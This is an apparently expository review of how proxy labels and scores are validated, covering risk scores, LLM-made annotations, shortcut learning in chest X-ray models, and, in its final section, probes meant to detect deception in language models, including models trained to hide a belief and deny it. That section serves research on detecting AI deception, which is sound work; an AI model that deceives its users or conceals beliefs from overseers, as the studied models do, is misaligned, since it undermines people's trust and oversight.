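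Zanger-Tishler and colleagues examined what this could do to a risk score. Of two people with the same number of past arrests, the one living in a heavily policed area is more likely to be arrested again, but may have committed fewer offenses to build up the same record. Using data on 25,918 felony arrests in one US county, the researchers trained models to predict re-arrest with and without an indicator for heavily policed areas. Because they could not observe future offending, they simulated it under different assumptions. The model without the indicator predicted offending better if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age and arrest record, and worse if they were sufficiently more likely to offend. A developer can't determine from the arrest data alone which assumption is right.

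Welfare fraud is hard to record because it depends on intent. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, describes a model at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions that used inaccurate claims as a stand-in for fraudulent ones, so the label covered honest mistakes as well as fraud. Citing 2024 *Guardian* reports, Coston adds that the model made systematically more errors for some groups, with differences by age, disability and other characteristics.

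The evidence here is weaker than in the health-care case. People with complicated circumstances may well make more honest mistakes, in which case the label would send fraud investigators to them. But ordinary prediction errors can also differ between groups. To distinguish these explanations, investigators could take a random sample of claims, decide which ones involved intent without seeing the scores, and compare fraud rates between groups among claimants with equal scores.

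### Coston's test for predicting the wrong thing

Auditors who cannot observe the intended outcome may still be able to check whether a score predicts something it should not. St George's Medical School in London abandoned an admissions algorithm that had learned from past decisions to screen out women and racial minorities. Leaving gender or race out of a model's inputs may not prevent this. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) left gender out of the inputs to a model that scored 1,112 applications to a master's program, but the embeddings of the applicants' documents still revealed gender almost perfectly. When they added an artificial bonus for men to the training scores, the model learned it. With the largest bonus, the model ranked almost no women in the top fifth of applicants.

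Coston turns this concern into a statistical test of discriminant validity, which works as follows.

1. The auditor names one or more *permissible proxies*, which are imperfect but reasonable stand-ins for the intended outcome, and an *impermissible proxy*, which the score should not be predicting. For law-school admissions, grades are permissible and gender is impermissible.
2. On data set aside for the purpose, the auditor calibrates the score to each outcome separately. This means fitting a curve that converts the score into a probability of that outcome, so a student's single score becomes one probability of good grades and another of being male.
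3. For each person and each outcome, the auditor computes a loss, which is small if the calibrated probability was close to what happened. One common choice is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true answer.
4. The auditor compares the losses. With one permissible proxy, the difference for person *i* is Δᵢ = *L*ᵢ(impermissible) − *L*ᵢ(permissible), and a rank test checks whether these differences tend to be positive. With several permissible proxies, the auditor ranks the losses within each person and tests whether the impermissible proxy tends to rank worse than it would by chance.

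The test starts by assuming that the score predicts the impermissible proxy at least as well as a permissible one. A score passes only if the data are strong enough to reject this assumption. The procedure is meant to limit the chance that a bad score passes, usually to 5%, but it sets no limit on how often a good score fails. A failure is inconclusive because the score may predict the wrong thing or the sample may just be too small. Coston recommends collecting more data and, if the score still fails, reconsidering the target instead of adjusting the model until it passes.

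Coston applied the test to a simple model that used law-school applicants' test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether their first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted of the four outcomes for 46% of students and the best-predicted for only 2%. It failed for race, coded as white or non-white, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of students. A version trained to hide race also failed.

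Even after calibration, an outcome that nearly everyone shares is easier to predict than one that is evenly split. In these data, 93% of students are white, while about half have above-median first-year grades. If the score were random, calibration would turn it into a 93% chance of being white and a 50% chance of above-median grades for every student. The average log losses would be about 0.25 for race and 0.69 for grades, so a random score would seem to predict race far better. A random score could likewise pass the audit if nearly everyone shared the permissible outcome and the impermissible one were evenly split. Measuring each loss against that of a constant prediction would reduce this problem.

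The AUC doesn't depend on how common an outcome is, and here it supports both of Coston's conclusions. It is 0.89 for race, 0.50 for gender, and between 0.63 and 0.76 for the permissible proxies.

The criminal-justice example is less clear. Coston tested COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with re-arrest within two years as the permissible proxy. The scores did not pass when the second outcome was being under 25 (*p* ≈ 1), and narrowly missed passing when it was being Black (*p* = 0.0255, against a threshold of 0.025). Yet the AUCs are nearly equal, at 0.70 for re-arrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black. The large difference between the two *p*-values is probably due largely to how common each outcome is, since only about 31% of even the highest-scoring quarter of defendants were under 25.

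Coston stresses that even a pass would have shown only that COMPAS predicts re-arrest better than it predicts youth or race, and re-arrest may be a poor measure of offending. The data also leave out defendants who stayed in jail, although courts use such scores to help decide whom to release.

### Is the second outcome any better?

One objection to all these audits is that the second outcome is also a proxy. A chronic condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, and the Black patients in the hospital data had fewer outpatient visits than the White patients. If more of their illnesses went undiagnosed, the true gap was larger than the audit found. Blood pressure and laboratory results depend less on a doctor's judgment, but they exist only for patients who were tested. These results show a gap in the same direction as the diagnoses, so the gap is unlikely to be an artifact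 of how doctors record diagnoses.

The program was meant to help patients, and the sickest patients may not be the ones it helps most. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also call cost a reasonable thing to predict, because the program aimed in part to save money. A randomized trial could settle whether predicted cost or predicted illness better identifies the patients who benefit. Researchers would assign eligible patients to the program by lottery and measure outcomes such as avoided emergencies.

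No such trial can reveal unrecorded crimes. Victim surveys and confidential self-reports could serve as further outcomes. These sources and arrest records each miss different offenses, so a finding that held across all three would be more convincing than one from arrest records alone.

Another reply is that a flawed score may still be better than what people would do without it. *Primary care practices' ability to predict future risk of expenditures and hospitalization* (2021) found that algorithms predicted costs and unplanned care more accurately than clinicians' intuition did, and that accuracy improved further when people reviewed the algorithms' results. But the study judged accuracy by cost and use of care, so it doesn't show that the algorithms were better at finding illness.

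The patients actually enrolled at the hospital accounted for 1.3% of the records and 3.3% of all active chronic conditions. In simulations by Obermeyer and colleagues, filling the same number of places by predicted cost would have covered 4.7% of the conditions, and filling them by predicted illness would have covered 7.6%. Black patients made up 19.2% of those actually enrolled, and would have made up 17.2% under the cost ranking and 29.2% under the illness ranking. The comparison with actual enrollment isn't a clean test of doctors' unaided judgment, because the doctors had information from the algorithm and because enrollment also depended on eligibility rules and on which clinic a patient attended.

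Liu and colleagues argue that a classifier should be compared with what the institution would otherwise do, which may be to follow a fixed list of priorities instead of using individual judgment. They mention New Jersey, where pretrial detention fell after the state adopted a risk score, but note that the effect of such scores is hard to separate from that of wider reforms. Randomly choosing which judges or doctors see the scores would separate the two. Researchers could then compare results with and without the scores, using detention, missed court dates and the best available evidence of new offenses for judges, and changes in patients' health for doctors.

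## Checks of labels made by language models and keyword rules

Researchers and companies use language models or keyword rules to label items in bulk, then treat the labels as data. An economist may have a model mark which of a million job postings offer remote work, then compare the pay of remote jobs with that of other jobs. A developer may label refusals with a list of phrases, then use those labels to test whether a score detects refusals. One wrong label hardly matters for these uses, unlike a wrong score that a hospital or court uses to make a decision about one person. But the errors together can change the result.

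The basic check is to draw a random sample, have people label it carefully, and compare the two sets of labels. Measuring only accuracy can mislead. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 patients, about half of whom took a drug that raised the log-odds of a bad reaction by 1.0. Three simulated annotators then looked for reactions in the patients' notes.

| Annotator's accuracy | Annotator's errors | Estimated effect of the drug (truth: 1.0) |
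|---|---|---|
| 85% | Random | 0.62 |
| 94% | Misses 25% of reactions in treated patients, 1% in untreated patients | 0.37 |
| 94% | Misses 3% of reactions in treated patients, 30% in untreated patients | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator gives the best estimate, because the other two make errors that depend on whether a patient took the drug. The right comparison therefore depends on how the labels will be used. Someone estimating how common reactions are should compare the totals from the two sets of labels. Someone comparing groups should look at the errors within each group, and someone planning a regression should run it with each set.

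### A label that misses the better-paid remote jobs

In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) found errors of this kind in a set of 35,618 LinkedIn job postings that state a salary. Employers had marked 4,787 of them (13.4%) as remote. Farahat used a small language model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5, to classify each posting as fully remote or not. He then estimated how much more remote jobs pay by comparing postings within ten groups formed from industry, experience level and type of work.

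If we treat the employers' marks as correct for now, remote jobs pay 0.150 log points more, or about 16%. With the model's labels, the estimate is 0.086, or about 9%. Farahat corrected one type of error at a time to find the cause of the difference between the two estimates.

| Labels used in the regression | Estimated pay gap (log points) |
|---|---|
| Employers' marks | 0.150 |
| Model's labels | 0.086 |
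| Model's labels without the false positives | 0.077 |
| Model's labels without the misses | 0.153 |
| Model's labels with the same number of misses, chosen at random | 0.128 |

The whole bias comes from remote postings that the model missed. Researchers usually check precision by reading some of the items that the model flagged. This label would have passed that check, because about 95% of the flagged postings are remote according to their own text. But the model missed 55% of the postings that employers had marked as remote.

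The postings the model missed were about twice as long as the ones it caught. The model reliably caught jobs that announced remote work at the top of a short posting, and tended to miss jobs that mentioned it once in a long posting. Long postings are typically for better-paid jobs, so within the same group the missed remote jobs paid about 8 log points more than the caught ones. Each such miss moves a well-paid job from the remote side of the comparison to the other side. The last row of the table shows that about a third of the bias comes from the number of misses and two-thirds from which jobs the model missed.

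Within one group of postings, the estimated gap τ̂ is related to the true gap τ by

τ̂ = (1 − *F* − *M*) τ + κ₁Δ₁ + κ₀Δ₀

*F* is the share of flagged postings that aren't remote, and *M* is the share of unflagged postings that are remote. Δ₁ is the average log pay of flagged remote jobs minus that of unflagged remote jobs. Δ₀ is the average log pay of flagged non-remote jobs minus that of unflagged non-remote jobs. The weights κ₁ and κ₀ are never negative. When *F* and *M* are small, κ₁ is close to the miss rate and κ₀ is close to *F*.

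In the group where remote jobs are rarest, the true gap is 0.417. *F* is 0.38 and *M* is 0.012, which reduces the gap to 0.251. The misses lower it by another 0.139 because they are better paid, and the false positives raise it by 0.029, to 0.141.

If the errors were random and remote jobs were rare, false positives would cause most of the bias. Random errors make Δ₁ and Δ₀ zero, so only *F* and *M* matter. In the group just described, 10 wrong flags make up 38% of the 26 flagged postings, while 44 misses make up only 1.2% of the 3,536 unflagged postings. If 3% of jobs are remote and the errors are random, misses cause as much bias as false positives only when there are about 33 misses for each false positive. But if the model misses half of the remote jobs, and the missed jobs pay more than the caught ones by half the true pay gap, about 1.4 misses for each false positive are enough to cause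 as much bias.

A researcher can't tell which case applies without reading some of the unflagged items. Farahat describes an earlier study in which Battaglia and colleagues drew 1,000 job postings from San Diego, read the 26 that a classifier had flagged as remote, and found that nine were flagged wrongly. They did not read the other 974, so they couldn't tell how many remote jobs the classifier had missed.

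Labelling more postings with the same model would not reduce the bias either. It would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. When Farahat resampled the LinkedIn data 200 times at full size, none of the 95% intervals from the model's labels contained 0.150.

### Conclusions that change with the annotating model

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often labelling errors change a study's conclusions. They repeated 37 annotation tasks from published social science with 18 language models and several prompts. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared each conclusion with the one the reference labels supported.

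The best models tested led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of the hypotheses, and small models for about half. Missing a real effect was more common than finding a false one. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humor to over 65% for classifying ideology with some models, and it approached 70% for results near the usual threshold of statistical significance. More accurate models led to fewer wrong conclusions, so newer models would probably do better. But accuracy explained little of the variation in risk, and the wording of the prompt explained almost none.

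These are the risks for a researcher who picks a reasonable model and prompt in good faith. Someone who wanted a particular result could try several models and prompts and report the combination that produced it. With those in the study, they could have produced a significant effect for 94% of the hypotheses that had no real effect, and reversed the direction of 68% of the real effects.

Yang and Wang found similar instability when they reanalyzed a randomized trial of literacy lessons with 5,494 first- and second-grade students. The lessons raised human graders' scores of the students' essays by 0.44 standard deviations. When eight language models scored the same essays, the estimated effect was positive and significant for every model, but it ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not produce the estimate closest to 0.44. Yang and Wang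 also reanalyzed a study of economic news on Russian state television, and using some of the models reversed the direction of the original finding.

Researchers can normally guard against selective reporting by preregistering their analysis plan, or publishing it before they have the data. This works poorly with a language model that is already available, because they can try the analysis first and register it afterwards. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering the analysis for the next model to be released, which the researcher can't yet run.

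### Correcting an estimate with a human-labelled sample

A sample with human labels can also correct the estimate. Prediction-powered inference measures how far off the cheap labels are on the sample, and adjusts the full estimate by that amount:

corrected estimate = cheap estimate on all items + (human estimate on the sample − cheap estimate on the sample)

Suppose a newspaper archive has a language model label 100,000 articles, and the model marks 20% of them as reporting an accident. The archivists read a random 500 and find that 26% report an accident, while the model marked 21% of the same 500. The corrected estimate for all 100,000 is 20 + (26 − 21) = 25%.

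The archivists could have ignored the model and reported 26%, with a standard error of about 2.0 percentage points. The corrected estimate is more precise if the model is usually right. Its standard error is about 1.3 points if the model missed 35 accidents in the sample and wrongly marked 10 articles.

Design-based supervised learning, a method from Egami and colleagues, uses the same idea for regressions and for samples in which some items were likelier to be chosen than others. It gives every item *i* a corrected label

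*Ỹ*ᵢ = *Ŷ*ᵢ + (*R*ᵢ / πᵢ)(*Y*ᵢ − *Ŷ*ᵢ)

and runs the analysis on those. *Ŷ*ᵢ is the cheap label and *Y*ᵢ the human one. *R*ᵢ is 1 if a person labelled the item and 0 if not, and πᵢ is the probability that the item entered the sample. An error found on an item with a 1-in-300 chance of selection therefore counts 300 times, to represent the similar items that no one read.

The correction requires that every item had a known, nonzero chance of selection and that the human labels are right. It requires no assumptions about the errors in the automated labels, so those errors may depend on pay or anything else. Methods that rescale an estimate by the label's error rates, by contrast, fail when the missed items differ from the caught ones.

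For the remote jobs, Farahat read 650 postings from both the flagged and unflagged sets and applied a correction of this kind within each group. The estimated pay gap rose from 0.086 to about 0.14, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.19.

That interval is wide because the precision now depends on how many postings people read. Farahat estimates that a researcher would have to read 2,100 to 3,000 postings, however many the model labels, to get a standard error of 0.03 for the effect on jobs that are already remote. Better labels reduce the number that must be read. Most postings that give only "United States" as their location are remote, and adding a rule based on this to the model's labels cuts the number to about 1,500.

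Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using human labels. Corrections such as design-based supervised learning brought false positives down to the intended rate, but they also missed more real effects, raising the false-negative rate by up to 60 percentage points. Analyzing 100 human labels alone gave a false-positive rate of about 10%, compared with 30–40% for mixing human and model labels without a correction. A researcher who needs to detect a small effect may therefore need many more human labels, and the model would then save less work than expected.

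### Proxy checks at Meta

The correction also fails if the human-labelled sample is not representative. Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *proxymate*, describe an open-source package from Meta that tests for this before anything else. It has four levels of checks:

1. Does the sample with trusted outcomes resemble the population, or can reweighting make it do so?
2. Does the proxy match the trusted outcome for individual items?
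3. Do the two give the same total or average effect?
4. Does the relationship hold across different periods, places or experiments?

A proxy that fails at one level can still be useful. A team at Meta wanted to know how experiments affected revenue minus unpaid bills. Measuring this takes more than 60 days, so the team used a model to predict the result immediately. The predictions were too noisy for individual cases and failed the precision checks at the second level. But in 27 comparisons from 22 past experiments, the predicted and actual effects had the same direction 23 times, and when the predicted effect was larger, the actual effect was larger by the same amount on average. The team now uses the predictions to decide whether an effect is positive, but not to estimate its size.

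A second team estimated what share of accounts on a messaging platform were scams. Experts had labelled about 42,000 of more than a million accounts, but these came from a review queue with a much higher share of suspicious accounts than the platform as a whole. Among the labelled accounts, 31.9% were scams. After the team reweighted these accounts to resemble the whole platform, the estimate was 3.0%.

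The team had three candidate proxies: a scaled-up form of human review and two language-model classifiers. The first agreed well with the experts on the unweighted sample, but after reweighting, the three caught only 17%, 32% and 30% of scams, respectively. Without reweighting, prediction-powered inference with the first proxy put the share of scams at 10.7%, more than three times the reweighted figure. The team rejected all three proxies.

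The 3.0% is uncertain too, because the labelled accounts covered only a small part of the population and a few of them received very large weights. Meta also altered the published figures to protect confidential data, though Darmon and colleagues say this preserved their relative sizes. Of the six uses of the package they report, four ended with a proxy in use and two with every candidate rejected.

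Their theory also gives a reason not to correct estimates automatically. If a proxy is already adequate, prediction-powered inference makes the estimate worse on average, because it adds noise from the labelled sample when there is no bias to remove.

### Scores validated by keywords from the same text

Developers also use labels made by language models and keyword rules to validate other scores. This can go wrong when the two measures agree because they share a method, a problem Campbell and Fiske warned about. In *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans*, Weon and Kang (2026) studied cases where the score and the label used to validate it are based on the same stretch of text.

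The first example is a score for finding prompts that one language model refuses and another answers. The score compares the first 50 characters of the two responses and is high when their wording differs. A keyword rule marks a disagreement when only one of those 50-character openings contains a refusal phrase. On 450 prompts, the score had an AUC of 0.985 when checked against the keyword rule. Its AUC was only 0.592 when checked against the decisions of a judge that used the complete responses.

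One prompt asked for the best way to steal a car. One model began with "I cannot provide instructions" and the other with a stock phrase about its thinking process. The openings were worded differently and only one contained a refusal phrase, so the score was at its maximum and the keyword rule marked a disagreement. But both models refused. Eleven of the 13 pairs that the rule marked were like this.

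This example is weak evidence by itself because the judge was unreliable. Of the 109 prompts that people also reviewed, the judge found disagreements in 15.6%, while the people found them in 2.8%. When Weon and Kang reduced the judge's disagreements to the human rate, too few remained in most reruns to draw a conclusion.

Weon and Kang got a clearer result from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The proxy was a rule that searches the response for the text of the correct answer, and the construct was whether the response was correct. They changed only how much of each response the score and the rule could use, and kept the models' responses, the scoring method, the rule and the judgments of correctness the same.

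With 50 characters, the score's AUC was 0.697 against the rule and 0.513 against correctness, a gap of 0.184. From 120 characters onward, the gap was never more than 0.045. So validation against the rule looked best when the score ranked correctness no better than chance. The answers can't explain why the gap shrank so early, because only 21% of the texts contained the correct answer within the first 120 characters. Stock opening phrases are a more likely cause.

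To see how much of the agreement came from the shared text, Weon and Kang kept the score unchanged and applied the same rule only to the text after the first 50 characters. The score still predicted whether the answer's text would appear there, with an AUC of 0.634. It carried some information about the rest of the response, but not about whether the response was correct.

Applying the rule to the complete response still includes the shared text, and it can also hide the problem. On HotpotQA, the score's AUC was 0.529 against the full-response rule and 0.513 against correctness. The gap was small because the score could predict neither the rule's labels nor correctness.

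Correct and incorrect responses may differ in both their openings and their endings, which could by itself raise the AUC on the later text above 0.5. To test whether this explained the gap, Weon and Kang shuffled the later-text labels among items with the same correctness label and recalculated the gap many times. It was below 0.014 in 95% of the shuffles, compared with an observed gap of 0.121, so correctness, as they recorded it, doesn't account for the association.

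They state three limits on what the method can identify:

- A gap that remains in the later text may mean that the proxy measures the wrong construct, or that an opening predicts later wording for reasons unrelated to the construct. The method can't separate the two.
- The audit's summary verdicts, such as "caution", depend on cutoffs that Weon and Kang chose.
- Each construct label comes from one response per model, and another response to the same prompt might have given a different label.

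The score is also a tool for testing, and no deployed system chooses between models by comparing 50 characters. Outsiders can rarely run this audit because it requires the full responses. Weon and Kang read 38 papers on systems that choose between models or decide when to defer, and found no released responses for any of them. Only three of the papers included a check of their own label against the construct it stood for.

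### Human labels as measurements

All these checks use some human judgment as the correct answer, but human labels can also be wrong. In Farahat's audit, 86% of the postings that the model seemed to flag wrongly as remote were remote according to their text, and their employers had not marked them. Farahat's two readers, a person and a second language model, at first agreed on only 67–73% of postings. They mostly disagreed about what counts as remote, for example, whether a job with some days at home qualifies.

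Seeing the outcome under study may also sway readers. When the human reader could see salaries, the relationship between pay and the reader's "remote" labels was about three times as steep as when salaries were hidden. The comparison covers only 200 postings and is not conclusive, but if readers do let salaries influence them, they would build the pay gap into the labels meant to test it. Farahat's procedure therefore hides the outcome. It also uses two readers and settles disagreements by a written rule.

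Better procedures can't help if people read an item differently and each reading is defensible. Chew and colleagues looked for such disagreements in a data set where four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another. The annotators labelled 500 items and explained their choices. Two months later they reviewed everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing whose they were.

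Labels on ambiguous items had nine times the odds of departing from the consensus that labels on other items had, but annotators had lower odds of rejecting their own labels on ambiguous items. Some annotators also accepted labels from certain colleagues more readily than labels from other colleagues, even after allowing for how strict each person was. Chew and colleagues take these results as evidence that the annotators held stable but different interpretations.

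The first result partly follows from the method, because the researchers identified ambiguous items from the same annotations. The study also covers only four people and one task. Two annotators may agree because they share a bad shortcut, such as relying on word overlap. But people who stand by their answers two months later are probably not just making careless mistakes.

A statistical correction can only move the estimate towards the result that these annotators, with these instructions, would have produced for every item. If they disagree about what they are measuring, a larger sample gives a more precise average of their views. A researcher can instead repeat the analysis under each defensible definition and see whether the conclusion changes. Farahat did this for postings whose text doesn't mention where the work takes place. The pay gap was 0.136 when these postings were classified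 by the employers' marks and 0.138 when they were all counted as not remote.

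## Experiments that change the cues a classifier can use

A classifier can give the right label by detecting something that merely accompanies the property it is supposed to detect. Suppose open water appears in 114 of the archive's 120 boat photographs and in 6 of the other 880. A program that detected only water would identify the boat photographs with a precision and recall of 0.95, and it would do about as well on held-out photographs from the same archive.

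Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call such a rule a shortcut in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. A shortcut works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed. It had learned to use position, and nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was the intended rule.

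Psychologists have long had this problem in animal experiments. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to tell colors apart in a maze but could no longer do so once researchers controlled for the smell of the paint.

To find out which cue matters, an experimenter needs cases where either the cue or the property is present without the other. The experimenter can remove the cue and keep the property (a boat in a dry dock), or keep the cue and remove the property (an empty sea). Testing the classifier on a new source, such as a boatyard's photographs, is usually easier, but many things change at once, so a drop in performance doesn't show which cue was responsible.

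### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020) noticed that many of these groups had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negatives from another, so any difference between the sources would predict the label perfectly.

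They rebuilt a data set of this kind from 408 positive images, collected from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 images from one US hospital system. They trained a standard image network on it. The network did very well on held-out images from the same data set but lost half of its predictive performance on a second collection, from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the rebuilt data set, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

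DeGrave and colleagues checked two other explanations. Simpler models had the same problem, so the network's complexity did not explain it. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and some infected patients may have had no visible signs of disease. But the gap remained when the researchers counted only images in which a radiologist had noted such signs.

To find the cues, the researchers used heat maps of the pixels that most affected the output. These highlighted the lungs in some images, but also the image borders and the markers that label the patient's left or right side. To test the markers, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. This raised the log-odds of COVID-19 by 13.85 for the negative image, multiplying the odds by about a million, and lowered them by 5.63 for the positive image, dividing the odds by about 280. In another negative image, moving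 the shoulders to the top corners multiplied the odds by about 700. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size in each test, and at most four had a larger effect. These figures are for individual images, so they don't show how often a marker changes the output this much.

Testing on images from a new source can also fail to reveal a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both collections. If either was related to COVID-19 in both places, a network could use it and still do well on the external test. The half of the performance that remained on the Spanish data may therefore not all have been due to signs of disease.

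Researchers can also test the data before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used classifiers that were each designed to detect a single cue, such as sharpness or contrast. These classifiers could tell positive from negative images in COVIDx, an early open data set, but not in three data sets that medical professionals had curated. This method can rule out only the cues it tests.

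### Newer medical models

Image generators now let researchers change one finding in a real X-ray. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) added one disease to each of a set of X-rays with no reported disease, then measured how four existing models' scores for other diseases changed. All four models' scores rose for diseases the researchers had not added. Even in Ark+, the model least affected overall, adding a lung mass raised the scores for other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points.

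Some of those increases may have been correct, because the generator sometimes changed more than requested. Radiologists reviewed 800 edited images and saw an unrequested enlarged heart in 35–50% of the images for most conditions and in 92% of those with added fluid in the lungs. They seldom saw medically unrelated conditions, though, so the changes they saw don't easily explain why adding fluid also changed the score for a hernia. The generator may also have made changes too subtle for a radiologist to see.

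The retraining results support the shortcut explanation. When Cooke and colleagues trained a model on both real and edited images, its AUC on real X-rays from other hospitals rose by 1–11% for five of six diseases. The model also learned a new shortcut. Each edited image had only one added disease, so the model tended to underestimate a second disease when one was already present.

Chest tubes, which doctors use to treat a pneumothorax (collapsed lung), are another well-known cue. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) tested simple classifiers built on the internal features of large medical image models. On small pneumothoraces, most did well when a tube was present, but none did better than guessing when it was absent. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a similar finding that six models trained on images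 and text did better on X-rays with chest tubes than on those without. Patients with and without tubes may differ in other ways, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than tests on edited images would be.

Some experiments remove the image entirely. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models from 2025 the questions from six visual benchmarks without the pictures. The models kept an average of 70–80% of their accuracy, and often described images they had never received. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat every leading model they tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. In a similar test, *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) found that GPT-5's score on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* fell from 80.9 to 67.6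 without the images.

The share of accuracy that a model keeps without images overstates its use of shortcuts, because it includes lucky guesses. On questions with four options, a model that scores 75% with images and guesses at random without them still keeps a third of its accuracy. The experiment shows that models can answer many of the questions from the text alone, but not that they ignore an image when they have one. Replacing the image with one that changes the correct answer would test whether they do.

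### What a "deception" probe measures

Probes can learn shortcuts too. To train a probe for deception, researchers need activations from honest and deceptive answers. They often get the deceptive answers by telling a language model to lie or to play a character who lies, so the probe may learn to detect the instruction, the role-play or the wording instead of deception.

In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history, so it evidently didn't depend on the topic. But every lie followed a prompt that proposed a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. According to the paper, the probe may have learned this difference instead of deception.

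Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the labels themselves are often doubtful. They want to detect strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A false answer can have other explanations:

- **Reflex.** A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.
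- **Role-play.** One benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent and has the president ask about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also narrated its own posture and gaze, as if writing fiction.
- **Changed belief.** When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to persuade it otherwise. If the prompt really changed what Gemini believed about itself, calling itself Qwen was not a lie.

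Smith and colleagues suggest testing competing explanations of a behavior by changing the situation. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it outside, or it may be trying to mislead its owner. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly skeptical, habit is more likely. Similarly, Gemini almost always stopped playing the benchmark's characters when told that it could. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack the reliably labeled examples needed to find out whether probes trained on simple lies can detect strategic deception.

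von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, chose a construct that is easier to label. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. They had three models answer yes-or-no questions both as an assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

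At first, each answer appeared after the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. The researchers then removed this cue by placing both the true and the false answer after the same character prompt. A separate test paired true answers that broke an instruction with false answers that obeyed it. For example, when a prompt asked for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, the probe had to rank a correct answer in round brackets above a wrong answer in square ones.

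The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A value below 0.5 means the probe tended to rank false answers as more truthful than true ones.

| What the probe's training examples contrasted | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
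| Replies to "Did you lie?" after honest and false answers | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| True and false statements of simple facts | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Simple facts, plus questions whose prompt demands a wrong answer | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The fourth probe shows why one intervention isn't enough. Its result barely changed when the prompts were the same, but it almost always ranked false statements that followed instructions above true statements that disobeyed them.

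The researchers trained their own probe, the last one, on examples designed to separate truth from obedience, so its perfect score in the last column is expected. Its score of 0.98 with the same character prompt is better evidence, because its training examples included none of these characters. Other shortcuts probably remain. On another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three of the researchers' tests of individual cues, but its AUC with the same character prompt was only 0.17.

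Whether such a low figure is a failure depends on what the probe is meant to detect. A developer who wants to catch false statements needs a probe that flags the flat-earther's answers. But if the prompt changed the model's beliefs, as Smith and colleagues think can happen, a probe for insincerity might correctly leave those answers unflagged.

The activations may contain a better signal than the one a probe learns. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trained probes on role-played deception and tested them on other kinds, such as concealing insider trading. When the probes could use only 8 to 15 selected components of the activations, they did nearly as well as probes trained directly on the new kinds. But selecting those components required labelled examples of the new kinds, which developers don't have for the deception that worries them most.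 Varied training examples help somewhat, raising the AUC on unseen styles by about 0.06 in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026).

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested detectors on models trained to conceal something, instead of models prompted to lie. One of the 13 models was trained to believe that the user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. The researchers kept only answers in which the model's written reasoning showed the belief. They also checked that the belief affected other tasks, such as choosing feminine endings in a French translation.

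Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of lies and honest answers that a detector labels correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. On prompted lies, two probes and a classifier based on answers to unrelated questions had median balanced accuracies of 0.81–0.85. On the trained models, the medians fell to 0.50–0.65. The probes' AUCs, which don't depend on a threshold, fell less, from 0.91 and 0.87 to 0.75 for both, so a better threshold would recover some of the lost accuracy.

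To find the cause, Cooney and colleagues prompted untrained models with the instructions about the user's gender. The "Did you lie?" probe still scored 0.85, which suggests that training the lie into the model lowered the probe's score on the trained models. The other two detectors did poorly even on the untrained models, so they seem not to work on this kind of lie.

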